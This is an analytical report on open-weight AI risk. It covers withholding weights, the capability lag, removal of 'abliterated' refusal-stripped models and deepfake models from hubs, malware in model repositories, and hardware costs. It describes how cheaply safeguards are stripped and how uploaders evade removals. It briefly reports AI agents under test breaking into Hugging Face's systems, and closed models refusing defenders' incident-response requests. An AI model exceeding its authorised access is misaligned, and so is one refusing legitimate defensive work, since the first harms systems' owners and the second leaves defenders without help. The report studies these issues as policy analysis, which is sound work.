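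*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is more open to publication. It argues that developers should set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities for open-weight models than for closed ones, because nobody can monitor or restrict an open model after its release. Z.ai, which published GLM-5.2, helped to write the framework, so at least one leading open-weight developer accepts this principle.

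None of these proposals is binding. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing some closed models for cyber risk, but it reportedly leaves out open-weight models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If so, open-weight models get the least official scrutiny, even though nobody can withdraw them after release.

In July 2026, reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models set off a public argument. More than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Google, Meta, NVIDIA and Hugging Face, as well as OpenAI, whose most capable models are closed. They admit that a developer loses control of weights on release and that modified versions are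 hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find flaws in a model they can examine. They also warn that a few closed providers would become single points of failure, and Anthropic's customers had experienced such a failure six weeks earlier.

Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded within days in a published statement. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He argued that barring American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop criminals or hostile states, which are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Instead, he wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

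Neither side wants a ban, so the disagreement is mainly about timing. The signatories warn against premature restrictions and want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants tests first, because he fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years. His argument is the stronger one on weights, because, as NTIA conceded, proof of harm may arrive only after release. But he concedes that tests would have to be global to be effective, with even the Chinese government taking part. Both sides have a financial stake, since many of the signatories earn money by hosting open models or selling the chips that run them, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

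### How withholding fails

An insider or outsider may steal withheld weights, or someone may leak them from a gated release, as happened with LLaMA. The signatories of the July letter point out that intruders can breach closed models too. A thief who gets into a developer's network still has to move a very large file. Transferring weights the size of Kimi K3's would take about 20 minutes over a fast data-centre link. If the developer capped outgoing traffic from the machines holding the weights at ten megabits per second, the transfer would take two weeks, and the security team would have a chance to notice it.

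Unlike someone who leaks weights, a government that steals them for its own hackers has strong reason to keep them secret. The public still can't use the model, and the developer may believe that withholding is working, even though one of the most dangerous possible users has an unmonitored copy.

Another developer can also publish an equivalent model, as the two graduates did with GPT-2, and the original developer can't prevent this however well it guards its servers. GLM-5.2 appeared while Fable 5 was off, but it wasn't an equal replacement. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard benchmarks, against Fable 5's 60. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out,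 but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Customers who switched gave up some capability and got a model that no outside party monitored.

Competitors can copy some of a model's abilities without access to the weights. In distillation, a developer sends a hosted model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Amodei claims that large-scale distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. He offers no measurement, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping the practice. The signatories of the July letter describe distillation as a common and legitimate technique, and want the law to deal only with unlawful extraction.

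A developer can make distillation harder by limiting requests and closing suspicious accounts. Its safeguards may also help, because a hosted model that refuses to write exploits gives anyone training on its outputs few examples to learn from. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 may be an example. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI, the model beat GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but fell far behind the leading American models and failed at the hardest levels of exploit development. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation, but this is a guess, since a shortage of computing power could have produced the same result. If it is right, a developer could keep competitors from copying a hazardous skill from a hosted model even while they copied its other abilities.

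Theft is unpredictable, but developers release equivalent models fairly regularly. Suppose that the weights have a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in any month (an invented figure) and that another developer will publish an equivalent model after six months. The chance that the weights are still secure by then is 0.99⁶, or about 94 per cent. Under these assumptions, withholding nearly always ends with the other developer's release rather than with theft, so how long it lasts depends mostly on the open-weight lag.

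### How long is the open-weight lag?

To measure the lag, researchers take the date *D* on which an open-weight model came out and look for the earliest date *T* on which any closed model had reached the same score. The lag is then

*D* − *T*

By this method, yaroslavvb puts GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index.

The research institute Epoch AI compares AI models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In May 2026 it used the index to estimate that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

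An average over many skills may hide the dangerous ones, so UK AISI measured hacking separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those suited to an expert with ten years' experience. Each model also attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network ten times. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the attack.

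| Source | What the test covered | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Several hard benchmarks combined | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | Best available, on average | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
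| UK AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the long attack than UK AISI's summary of a four-to-seven-month lag suggests. It scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and wasn't among the best at hacking when it came out.

These figures are approximate. Epoch gives the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a margin of error from about 148 to 159. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, so on the central estimates Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. At the top of its margin, Kimi K2.6 would almost have matched GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days after it. The errors in different models' scores are probably somewhat correlated, so the uncertainty is smaller than this comparison implies, but a one-month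 difference between two estimates of the lag still means little.

The choice of test matters more. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. It concludes that public benchmarks understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because private testers often access Chinese models through third-party hosts, which may serve a slightly worse version. UK AISI's figures could also be too high, because the institute made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models.

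The lag isn't shrinking steadily, either. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated it at 5 to 22 months depending on the task, according to Özcan and colleagues. An Epoch estimate made before the one of May 2026 put the average at three months. UK AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks fell after 2025, but in October 2026 Epoch's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. The two institutes use different tests, so the higher October figure doesn't necessarily mean the lag has grown.

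The past lag is also a poor guide to when open-weight models will match a sudden advance. In April 2026, UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps ever in hacking ability, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A lag of four to seven months would put open-weight equivalents between August and November. But the institute warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight developers will repeat those jumps, and Kimi K3 hadn't matched them when its weights came out in late July.

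These estimates apply only to a developer at the frontier. When a developer further back withholds a model, the delay is much shorter. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2 to itself, people who wanted a downloadable model with those hacking skills would have waited about six weeks, until Moonshot AI published the stronger Kimi K3.

### What a delay of months is worth

Delaying release is most useful in computer security, where defenders can use the time to fix weaknesses that attackers would exploit. A software company with early access to Mythos 5 can search its own code for flaws and send customers fixes before a comparable model is available to download. UK AISI calls this period "preparation time". The delay helps only defenders who have access to the best closed models, so a developer that withholds weights and also refuses defenders hosted access loses much of the benefit.

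Some defenders gain more than others. A cloud provider can fix a flaw across its own machines in days, while other organisations have to install the fix themselves, and many take months or never do it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't. Four months may be enough for a software company to publish a fix but not for a hospital to install it. A hospital that still hasn't installed the fix when an equivalent open-weight model comes out is about as exposed as before.

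In biology, a delay of months does less to improve defences. Amodei writes that countermeasures to a new virus would take several years to develop even in the best case. Six months might be enough for a government to improve disease monitoring or the screening of synthetic DNA orders, but not to prepare vaccines against threats nobody has identified. The delay would still postpone the danger by six months, which has some value in itself if the danger is great enough.

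If the leading developers always withheld their best weights, and others always caught up six months later, every capability would still become public, six months behind the frontier. Defenders would have six months to prepare for each new model, and would have to prepare again for the next. The leading developers would also gain, because they could sell something that nobody could yet download for free. That gives outsiders a reason to check a developer's claim that its model is too dangerous to publish, though it is not an argument against withholding.

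### What withholding costs

The controls that a developer keeps on a model also restrict lawful users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions. Even after the August update, the model passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker one, and Anthropic says that professional biologists and drug developers can't yet use it for their work. The company argues that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifiers. That is reasonable, but the controls still hinder biologists, almost none of whom pose a danger.

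Hosted models can also be more expensive. UK AISI estimated that one run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The difference would matter both to a small company testing its own network every week and to a criminal attacking a thousand networks.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-known example of defenders using open weights. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, as The Next Web reports. Investigators of such an attack may have to show a model malicious code and ask what it does. Fable 5 might well have refused, because Anthropic designed its classifiers to block ambiguous security questions, including some that are probably harmless. With an open-weight model, investigators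 can also keep the evidence on the company's own machines, and no supplier or government can cut off access during the emergency. For these reasons, Tse and colleagues count incident response among the main benefits of open weights.

One incident can't settle how large this benefit is. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) credits the model with an unexpected rescue, which is a stronger claim than that it helped. A closed model with fewer safeguards, like the one members of Glasswing can use, might have helped as much, but Hugging Face didn't have access to one. Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that the systems that stopped this attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls that overstated and says that the industry shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities. Hugging Face employs people who know how to run a large model and interpret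 its answers under pressure. Most organisations have nobody with those skills, and a criminal gang that has such people can also download GLM-5.2.

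## Can removals slow the spread of modified versions?

A hub can't tell whether someone downloading GLM-5.2 is a defender or a criminal, but it can remove versions that someone has altered for a harmful purpose. Each altered version has its own page and uploader, so the hub can delete it without affecting people who use the original.

An original model may be lawful and useful even when a modified version isn't. A general image generator can draw landscapes and logos, while a version trained further on photographs of one actress and advertised for pornography has a much narrower use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report*, note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers have begun to write separate offences for such models.

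Among modified language models, critics worry most about those that no longer refuse requests. People can cheaply remove the safeguards from open weights, and uploaders call the result "uncensored" or "abliterated". Removing refusals adds no knowledge to the model, but further training can add something the original lacked, such as the likeness of a particular person.

### Counting models without safeguards

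Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 in May 2026, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR carried by WXXI News. Stokel-Walker (2026) gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July 2026 in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI newsletter Transformer. His count also includes models tagged "uncensored" or with the name of a popular tool for removing refusals.

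Other researchers have searched more broadly. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the names, tags and descriptions of models on Hugging Face for a list of keywords that included "roleplay". Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, relied less on labels. They started from 1,218 known uncensored models, traced which models and data people had used to make other models, and trained software to infer which of the rest were also uncensored. They then checked a random sample of 84 results and found that all were uncensored. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, produced the highest count, which CBS News reported in *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026).

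| Source | Date of count | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| WXXI News (NPR) | 2024 | Abliterated models | About 600 |
| WXXI News (NPR) | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags | Over 6,500 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories that match a list of keywords | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | Models traced through their origins | 11,598 |
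| CBS News (Tech Against Terrorism) | Late September 2026 | Repositories advertised as uncensored or without safeguards | Over 29,000 |

These counts don't form a single trend. The September 2026 figure is more than four times the July figure, but most of the difference probably comes from the definitions. NPR's two figures are the most comparable, and they suggest roughly tenfold growth in about two years. The models are still a small part of the hub. Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories made up about 0.4 per cent of the more than 2 million on Hugging Face at the time.

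A tag is the uploader's own label for a model, but it is fairly good evidence that the model refuses less. Sokhansanj gave 20 of the modified models 50 unsafe prompts, and on average they complied with 80 per cent, against 19.2 per cent for unmodified models. But counting tags misses models whose uploaders don't advertise the modification, and it counts some models many times, because people upload the same model compressed to different sizes. One account held 1,593 of Sokhansanj's repositories. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, mentions hundreds of stripped versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

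Lin and colleagues' method has a different weakness. The most downloaded model on their list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, with over 19 million downloads. It is an original release that Mistral AI published without safeguards, so a hub that removed every derivative on the list would still leave it up.

A tag also doesn't show that a model is dangerous. In October 2026 the YouTuber PewDiePie released Ajax, an "uncensored" version of a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs*, Ajax is mainly meant to search the web and handle email and calendars on a home computer. He says he kept limits on requests that involve harming people, but it is unclear what those limits are.

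There is less evidence of actual misuse than of how many models exist. Lin and colleagues searched seven directories of AI tools and found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, for purposes ranging from erotic role-play to writing malicious code. On three underground forums they found 32 listings involving such models, and experienced users teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. Most private use leaves no trace that researchers could count.

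### The GLM-5.3 removal of October 2026

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on 25 August 2026, under a licence that noze's *GLM-5.3* describes as close to MIT's. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic found in September that the model wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12 per cent of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

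In early October, Hugging Face took down a GLM-5.3 derivative advertised in its name as abliterated for offensive cyber use. When Stokel-Walker's article appeared on 11 November, the same uploader still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, whose name did not mention attacks. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The uploader claimed that this model refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests, and also offered an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1. Other accounts still advertised models for offensive hacking. One had a GLM-5.3 derivative that its makers said they had tested at producing ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types.

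Hugging Face's content policy, dated 10 April 2025, seems to cover at least the models that uploaders advertise for attacks. The copy in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* prohibits content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Hugging Face can remove the content and suspend the account. It also reserves discretion to moderate material outside the listed categories, so it had the power to remove all of these models.

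People can argue over whether the word "designed" covers a general model that has only lost its refusals. GitHub faces a similar problem with security material that both attackers and defenders can use. It allows this material and restricts it only in rare cases of widespread abuse, according to GitHub's *Active Malware or Exploits*. When GitHub decides whether an AI tool breaks its rules on abusive media, it considers, among other things, how the maker markets the tool, according to its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*. Staff can check marketing easily because they don't have to run the model, but an uploader can also change it easily, for example by deleting two words from the model's name, without changing the weights.

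A rule about marketing could explain why Hugging Face removed one of the uploader's GLM-5.3 models and left the other, but not why the model advertised for ransomware stayed up. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. Perhaps nobody had reported the models that stayed up. Users can flag models, and Lin and colleagues found that the company acted only on users' reports, although it says it moderates continuously. It has been inconsistent before. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company removed models that imitated the Chinese president singing but left up similar models of Joe Biden.

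Another clause of the policy could apply much more widely. Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that someone could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. A person who removes a model's refusals has done nearly the opposite. In Tech Against Terrorism's tests, an Alibaba model with its refusals removed wrote a tribute to a named terrorist. But ConductAtlas lists the clause among the duties of Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone, and "appropriate steps" could require very little.

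The October removal probably did almost nothing to reduce access to GLM-5.3 without refusals, because anyone who wanted the deleted model could find a close substitute on the same account. But Hugging Face removed only one of a group of near-equivalent models, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen if a hub removed them all.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai, a website for sharing image models, tried a removal on a much larger scale. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 publicly downloadable models for making deepfakes (fabricated images of identifiable people). Most were on Civitai and the rest on Hugging Face. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Many such models are small add-on files that work only with a general image generator and adapt it to one person's likeness.

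On 22 May 2025, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, including innocent ones. According to Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), specialist payment companies required the change before continuing talks, and Civitai had to complete it that week. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (2025) reports that Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. 404 Media expected the ban to hamper makers of non-consensual pornography significantly, "at least temporarily".

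Users had started saving the models before the announcement. They began organising on the chat service Discord earlier in May, when Civitai indicated that payment processors were forcing it to change its rules. By mid-July they had put more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (2025). The Discord channel had hundreds of members, some of whom shared software that copied models across in batches.

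Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. This is more than Hawkins and colleagues had counted on both sites, perhaps because their definition of a deepfake model excluded some models of real people. On Wagner and Cetinic's count, about a tenth of the deleted models had turned up on Hugging Face within eight weeks. The ban may still have been less than 90 per cent effective, because the archivists were still uploading, 404 Media may have missed some copies, and the tenth that reappeared could account for most of the use if people saved the most popular models first.

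The re-uploads were harder to find than the originals. The archivists gave them generic names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name found nothing. Users had to look up the deleted model on a separate website and follow a link to the new copy.

But the archivists hadn't disguised the files themselves. Civitai identified each file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, which is the same for identical files. 404 Media found the re-uploads by entering details of the deleted models into the archivists' website, which accepted hashes as well as names. Hugging Face could have compared the deleted models' hashes with those of the files on its servers and found every exact copy, whatever its name. An uploader could defeat this check by altering the file slightly, but would have to do so for every model.

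Hugging Face didn't respond to 404 Media, and the models were still online more than a week after the report. It acted after Transformer sent it links to models that its journalists had reviewed for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* (2025), including one that its uploader had made for sexual images of a teenage-looking actress. By 24 July Hugging Face had removed some but not all of these models, and it hadn't banned the few prolific users who seemed to have uploaded much of the collection. A spokeswoman said staff were always working to identify content that broke the company's guidelines, and asked people to report any they knew of.

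Hugging Face's policy bans sexual content made without explicit consent, but not every model of a real person, so its staff had to judge models one by one. Civitai's rule covered every real person, so it was simpler to apply. Under that rule, Civitai also removed models that people might have used for satire, such as two of Vladimir Putin.

### What it costs to remake a derivative

Civitai's users saved their models. Nobody would need to do this for many language models whose refusals have been removed, because anyone with the original could recreate the modified version.

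Suppose that each person who wants a derivative is prepared to spend a certain amount of effort, *v*, to get it. Call the effort of downloading it *d*, of finding another copy *s*, and of remaking it from the original *m*. After a removal, a person takes whichever of the last two routes is easier. The removal therefore stops only the people for whom

*d* ≤ *v* < min(*s*, *m*)

If remaking the model is about as easy as downloading it, hardly anyone falls between the two limits.

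As an illustration with invented figures, suppose 1,000 people want a model and no other copy is left. Of these, 600 would spend up to an hour on it, 300 up to a day, 90 up to a month and 10 up to a year.

| Time needed to remake the model | People the removal stops |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0 |
| 3 hours | 600 |
| 1 week | 900 |
| 3 months | 990 |

One person who remakes the model can upload it for everyone else. As with re-uploads, the number of people who could do this matters most. If each has a 1 per cent chance of remaking and uploading the model, a new public copy is almost certain with 1,000 such people and unlikely with ten. When remaking is easy, the removal race can restart even if nobody kept a copy of the modified version, because people can remake it from the original.

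Small language models without refusals are near the top of the table. NPR reported that removing a model's refusals can take as little as a few minutes, and Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 is enough. Tech Against Terrorism found that versions of popular models with their refusals removed appear within three days of the original's release. If a hub removed one of these versions while the original stayed online, it would do very little to slow the spread.

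*Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on Tech Against Terrorism's research, explains that stripping a model's guardrails gets harder as models grow and often makes them perform worse. Fewer people have the hardware to alter and test a trillion-parameter model, so taking down a well-made version could inconvenience many people who couldn't produce it themselves, but only until another capable team posts one. According to the article, people have stripped some large models within days of release.

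Making a model of a real person requires pictures of them, and some users would rather pay someone else to do it. Civitai once let users offer a reward for the best model of a chosen person, in a virtual currency that they could buy with real money. Removing such a model would help most when few people know the victim. Pictures of a film star are easy to find, so somebody else can make a new model, while perhaps only a former partner has enough pictures of a private person. He would still have his own copy after a removal, but strangers who had not already downloaded the model could probably neither find nor rebuild it.

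The same reasoning applies to a derivative trained on scarce technical data, such as a private collection of working exploits. Other people couldn't recreate it from the original model alone. It is unclear whether the GLM-5.3 derivative that Hugging Face removed had any such training. If its maker only removed the refusals, the hacking ability came from GLM-5.3 itself, which anyone could still download.

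### Critics of the hubs and defenders of availability

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can strip models themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that a hub offering stripped models to everyone is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Tech Against Terrorism wants public hubs to prohibit stripped models and governments to track their distribution. In the group's tests, a stripped version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored about 3 out of 100 for safety, compared with 97 for the original. The group supports open weights in general and wants developers to build models whose refusals are harder to remove.

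The critics can also point out that a few accounts supply most of the downloads of these models. In Sokhansanj's data, the top five accounted for 60.6 per cent and the top twenty for 85.8 per cent, so a hub could disrupt most of the supply by acting against a handful of users. Two thirds of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found on Hugging Face had also not spread to any of the five other platforms they checked. But several of the largest suppliers appear to be individuals who convert and host models in bulk, and others could take over that work.

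Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, sees AI models as tools, like search engines. He objects to a few large companies deciding what people may ask. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful", because refusals can also block helpful work. For example, he said, closed models refused to help his company respond to the July attack.

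That example supports open weights better than it supports stripped derivatives. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) identifies the model as GLM-5.2 and doesn't mention anyone removing its refusals. NPR's report supports stripped derivatives more directly. In it, Schwartz says that models without refusals are useful for cybersecurity research and for catching criminals. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, says that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

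The arguments for and against removing modified models are both weaker when the models are easy to remake. If a criminal needs only a few minutes to strip the safeguards from a small model, removing the public copies won't stop him. But a security researcher can do the same, so removal wouldn't hinder her much either. For small models, the benefits and drawbacks of removal depend largely on casual users, who would download a finished model but wouldn't make one. A ban would also require staff to decide which models it covered, and they would sometimes delete harmless ones such as Ajax.

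Evidence about casual users is scarce. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no sign that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it tested. It could easily have missed some, because people run these models on their own computers. Weidmann is already working to keep his tool available if hubs start to take down abliterated models, which would help people who are willing to learn how to use it. Hunter worries about a different kind of user, an isolated person whom a cheerful chatbot encourages to act on a violent idea. A removal might stop someone like that if he would have clicked on a download link but not looked any further.

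## Can removals make weights harder to find and run?

A casual user relies on the hub for nearly everything. The hub stores the file and provides a search page, rankings that give a sense of the model's popularity, an account name that suggests who made it, and an automatic check for malicious code. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio can fetch a listed model and start it with one command or a few clicks. After a removal, the file may survive as a torrent, but a newcomer has to find the torrent, decide whether to trust it and set the model up by hand.

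### What a listing is worth

Two malware cases from 2026 give some idea of how widely a file can spread when a hub lists it, and how soon anyone notices a problem. They are only a rough guide, because they involve harmful programs packaged with models rather than dangerous capabilities in the weights.

On 7 May, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, the imitation OpenAI model that showed about 244,000 downloads. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository's makers copied the page of the real release almost word for word and added an instruction to run a file that stole passwords. Nobody knows how many people ran it. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours. Its makers probably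 faked most of its 667 likes as well as its downloads, because 657 of the accounts that liked it had names in one of two formulaic patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits.

Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (2026) notes that download counts serve as informal signs that a model is safe. High counts therefore attract users. Hugging Face held over 180,000 compressed models in January 2026, and hardly anyone can inspect even a few of them. Unlike a torrent, a trending list also shows a model to people who weren't looking for it.

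Düzgün (2026) describes the second case in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. A scan on 26 November of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious models in GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers. By the next day they had 2,428 downloads. Düzgün calls these "victims" in the title but points out that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people.

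ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,488 of the downloads to one model, an "abliterated" version of a popular Chinese model. It came from Mir2k, which Cornelißen's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) describes as a new account that had uploaded its two malicious models on 22 and 24 November. An account with no reputation had therefore attracted around 300 downloads a day or more, about as many as the WizardLM 2 re-upload gets, though some may have been automated or faked. The model's name probably attracted many of the downloads. Mir2k had also created twelve empty repositories named after models that people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B, presumably to catch searches for them.

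### How long a bad file stays up

Hugging Face had disabled all five models by 29 November. That day, Cornelißen found that Ollama's own library still offered a file identical to one of them, with 173 downloads. He identified it without downloading the model, by comparing the file's hash with the one Düzgün had published. Ollama could have done the same. If hubs exchanged the hashes of files they remove, each could find exact copies on its own servers.

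Other malicious content has lasted much longer. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models that evaded the hub's scanner, apparently because their makers had compressed them in an unusual format. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands* covers 42 fake login pages that Aikido Security found on 16 October 2026.

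| Malicious content | Time online when found | Removal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake OpenAI repository | Probably under a day | By the next morning | HiddenLayer |
| Six repositories with a near-identical program | 13 days | Not stated | HiddenLayer |
| Mir2k's two models | 2 and 4 days | Within 3 days | Düzgün; Cornelißen |
| Two models that evaded the scanner | Over 8 months | Date not stated | Help Net Security |
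| 42 fake login pages | Over a year for 23 of them | Within 13 days | Infosecurity Magazine |

The top two rows are worth comparing because their malicious programs were nearly the same. HiddenLayer first described the fake OpenAI repository while it was still trending. The company found the six other repositories, which had been up since 24 April, only after noticing that some of the suspicious accounts followed their uploader. A prominent file attracts researchers as well as users. An uploader can avoid researchers by choosing a dull name and staying out of the rankings, but most casual users will then miss the file too. A hub's removals can therefore reduce how many people come across a model, even if some copies stay online for years.

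Hazardous capabilities are harder to detect than malware. Düzgün's software looks for definite signs, such as extra data after the end of the weights or hidden instructions in the small program that prepares each prompt, without running the model. A model's ability to write exploits has no such signs. If testing one repository took an hour on one machine, testing all 3.27 million would take 373 years, or about four and a half months on a thousand machines. Virus scans wouldn't help, and Cornelißen notes that Hugging Face's scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, while a compressed 8-billion-parameter model is twice that size. Somebody has to identify a hazardous model by other means before a hub can search for its copies.

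Uploaders can also plan for removals and keep replacing what is taken down. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog found 3,501 such pages on Hugging Face and 1,559 linked repositories on GitHub. The accounts had given one another's repositories about 340,000 stars, GitHub's version of likes. JFrog's researchers think the attackers expected each batch to last a couple of days and prepared the next one in the meantime. Re-uploading a trillion-parameter model thousands of times would be much harder, but a page that only links to a torrent is tiny, so an organised group could keep replacing such pages while the weights stayed elsewhere.

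### What it takes to run a model

Once people have a model's files, they need enough memory to hold the weights while the model works. If the weights take up *S* gigabytes and one processor has *M* gigabytes of memory, the number of processors needed is at least

*N* = *S* / *M*, rounded up

The table applies this to a common data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The first three rows assume 4 bits per weight, and the last uses the size of Kimi K3's published files.

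| Model | Memory for the weights | Minimum hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4 gigabytes | A laptop |
| 70 billion | 35 gigabytes | One processor, or a desktop with plenty of memory |
| 1 trillion | 500 gigabytes | 7 processors |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 1,560 gigabytes | 20 processors |

A model also needs memory for the conversation, which it handles as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, Llama 3.1 8B stores 2,048 two-byte numbers in each of its 32 layers, or about 131 kilobytes in all. A conversation of 8,000 tokens, long enough for a substantial document, adds about one gigabyte. The model and conversation together fit comfortably on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory.

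The laptop is fast enough, too. To produce each token, a computer has to read all the weights the model uses for that token. If the laptop reads 100 gigabytes a second from memory, it can read 4 gigabytes of weights up to 25 times a second. It can therefore produce up to 25 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

The same laptop can run a much bigger model, though slowly, by reading the weights from its drive as it needs them. Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, which is 16 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. A drive that reads 5 gigabytes a second would need about 3.2 seconds per token, so a 500-token answer would take 27 minutes. That may be tolerable for a single question, but an automated attack on a company network involves many more steps. If the attack took a million tokens, the laptop would need 37 days, while a server producing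 100 tokens a second would finish in under three hours.

### Cloud and inference providers

Few people own such a server. If a data-centre processor costs $30,000 to buy or $3 an hour to rent (round figures for illustration), eight would cost $240,000 to buy but about $4,000 to rent for a week. Most people who want to run a trillion-parameter model at a useful speed therefore depend on someone being willing to rent them the machines.

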